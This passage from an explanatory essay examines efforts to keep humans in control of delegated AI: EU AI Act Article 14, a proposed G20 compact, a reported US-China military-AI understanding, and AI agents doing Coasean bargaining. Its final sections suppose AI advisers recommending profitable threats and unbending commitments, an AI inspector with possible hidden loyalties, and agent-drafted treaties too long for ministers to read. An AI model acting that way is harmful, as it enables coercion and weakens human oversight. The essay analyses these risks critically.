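The European Union has gone further and written human control into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help to run power grids. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. Suppliers must also help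 overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

This is close to what control requires, which is the practical ability to check, correct and stop a system. A neighbouring article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. National authorities can demand documents. For a large firm, the fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As long as the authorities catch violators, a company that pays for proper oversight need not fear that a rival in the European market will undercut it by skipping oversight.

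Firms do not have to comply yet. The EU postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Technical standards were late, but businesses had also complained about the burden, and competitive pressure of this kind can delay even a binding rule meant to restrain it.

Article 14 also leaves out most everyday delegation. A carton buyer's AI agent is not on the high-risk list, so the biscuit maker could let it run unattended, though the firm would need an overseer for software that ranked applicants for the buyer's job. Where the law does require an overseer, attention is harder to mandate than a stop button. Bastani and Cachon showed that keeping a person alert beside a reliable machine is expensive. An inspector can confirm that an overseer has training and a working button,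 but would have to plant errors to find out whether the overseer reads the output.

### Promises between governments

A European rule does not bind developers or armies elsewhere. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 suits such a deal because it is small and includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, its declarations are not legally binding, and Britain has so far offered only a list of subjects, not a draft agreement.

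The United States and China may have made a narrower promise. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". In 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded in writing that Xi and President Biden wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

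Neither army could easily check the other's promise. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike. The word "involved" is also loose, since an officer who confirms a new target every thirty seconds is involved in each decision but has almost no influence over it. A hotline for AI incidents, which the two governments agreed to in September, requires less of them and may be more useful, because each side wants the other to answer when something goes wrong.

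| Attempt | Who is covered | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | One company | Outside evaluators working in the company | Lost reputation |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Auditors whom the companies hire | Lost reputation |
| Article 14 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | National authorities, from December 2027 | Fines |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Undecided | Undecided |
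| US-Chinese understanding | Two governments | Nobody | None |

Only Article 14 meets Ostrom's three main conditions, and it does not limit how much anyone delegates. No measure in the table resembles the automation tax, which would make each firm pay for the harm its delegation does to others.

### Could AI advisers make bargains easier?

People may eventually have better tools for making agreements than companies and diplomats had in 2026. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that people harmed by the side effects of someone's activity could pay that person to stop. They seldom do, because it costs too much to find everyone affected, negotiate and enforce the deal. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could remove much of this cost. Each person's agent could negotiate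 with thousands of others at once, based on its owner's preferences. The state would still set basic rights and enforce the agreements.

Suppose the biscuit maker's night deliveries wake 1,000 residents, each of whom would pay $5 a month for quiet. Moving the deliveries to the daytime would cost the firm $2,000 a month, so everyone could gain from a deal. If negotiating and collecting the money costs $10 a month per resident, the deal is not worth making. If agents can do it for 10 cents per resident, the residents could pay the firm $3,000 a month and still be $1,900 better off.

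Easy negotiation does not solve Olson's problem, however. If the other 999 residents are going to pay for quiet nights, the last one gets them for free, so a good agent would advise its owner to stay out. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000), Avinash Dixit and Olson assumed that the people who join a negotiation always reach an efficient deal at no cost, and found that large groups would still usually fail because too few people would join. The agents could offer a contract that lapses unless all 1,000 residents sign, so that nobody could benefit without signing, but then one stubborn resident could block it.

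AI looks more promising as a monitor, which the firms in the layoff model lacked. An AI inspector could read a rival's records, report only whether the rival had kept its promise, and then delete what it had read. Companies could prove that they had delayed a model while keeping their methods secret, and two armies might do something similar. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, so they would need to agree on who builds it and how to test it for hidden loyalties.

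Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because rivals would also use capable advisers against each other. Once people pay for restraint, threats become profitable. A firm that had never wanted night deliveries could schedule some just to be paid to cancel them. If its adviser could work out the most the residents would pay, it would advise the firm to demand almost that much.

Threats between states are more dangerous. Suppose two governments could together gain $10 billion by slowing an arms race, and each government's adviser finds that its government would get a larger share by committing in advance to accept no less than $7 billion. If both commit, their demands total $14 billion and the deal fails, although either commitment would have worked against a rival that had not made one. Software could issue such commitments faster than officials can talk to each other, and could make them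 harder to withdraw. Better advisers might foresee this failure and avoid it, but each would still prefer that the other side back down.

The two camps partly agree. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, and Krier accepts that bargaining needs laws around it. The chip-trading and die-roll experiments fit both views. They suggest that AI agents will help most with bargains that include everyone affected, and least with deals that harm people who have no agent in the negotiation.

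Bargaining through agents is also a form of delegation. Two advisers might negotiate a treaty overnight with thousands of conditions, each sensible, that no minister has time to read. The ministers could reject it, but if it was clearly better than no treaty, they would probably sign, for the same reason Aghion and Tirole's busy manager approves the shortlist.
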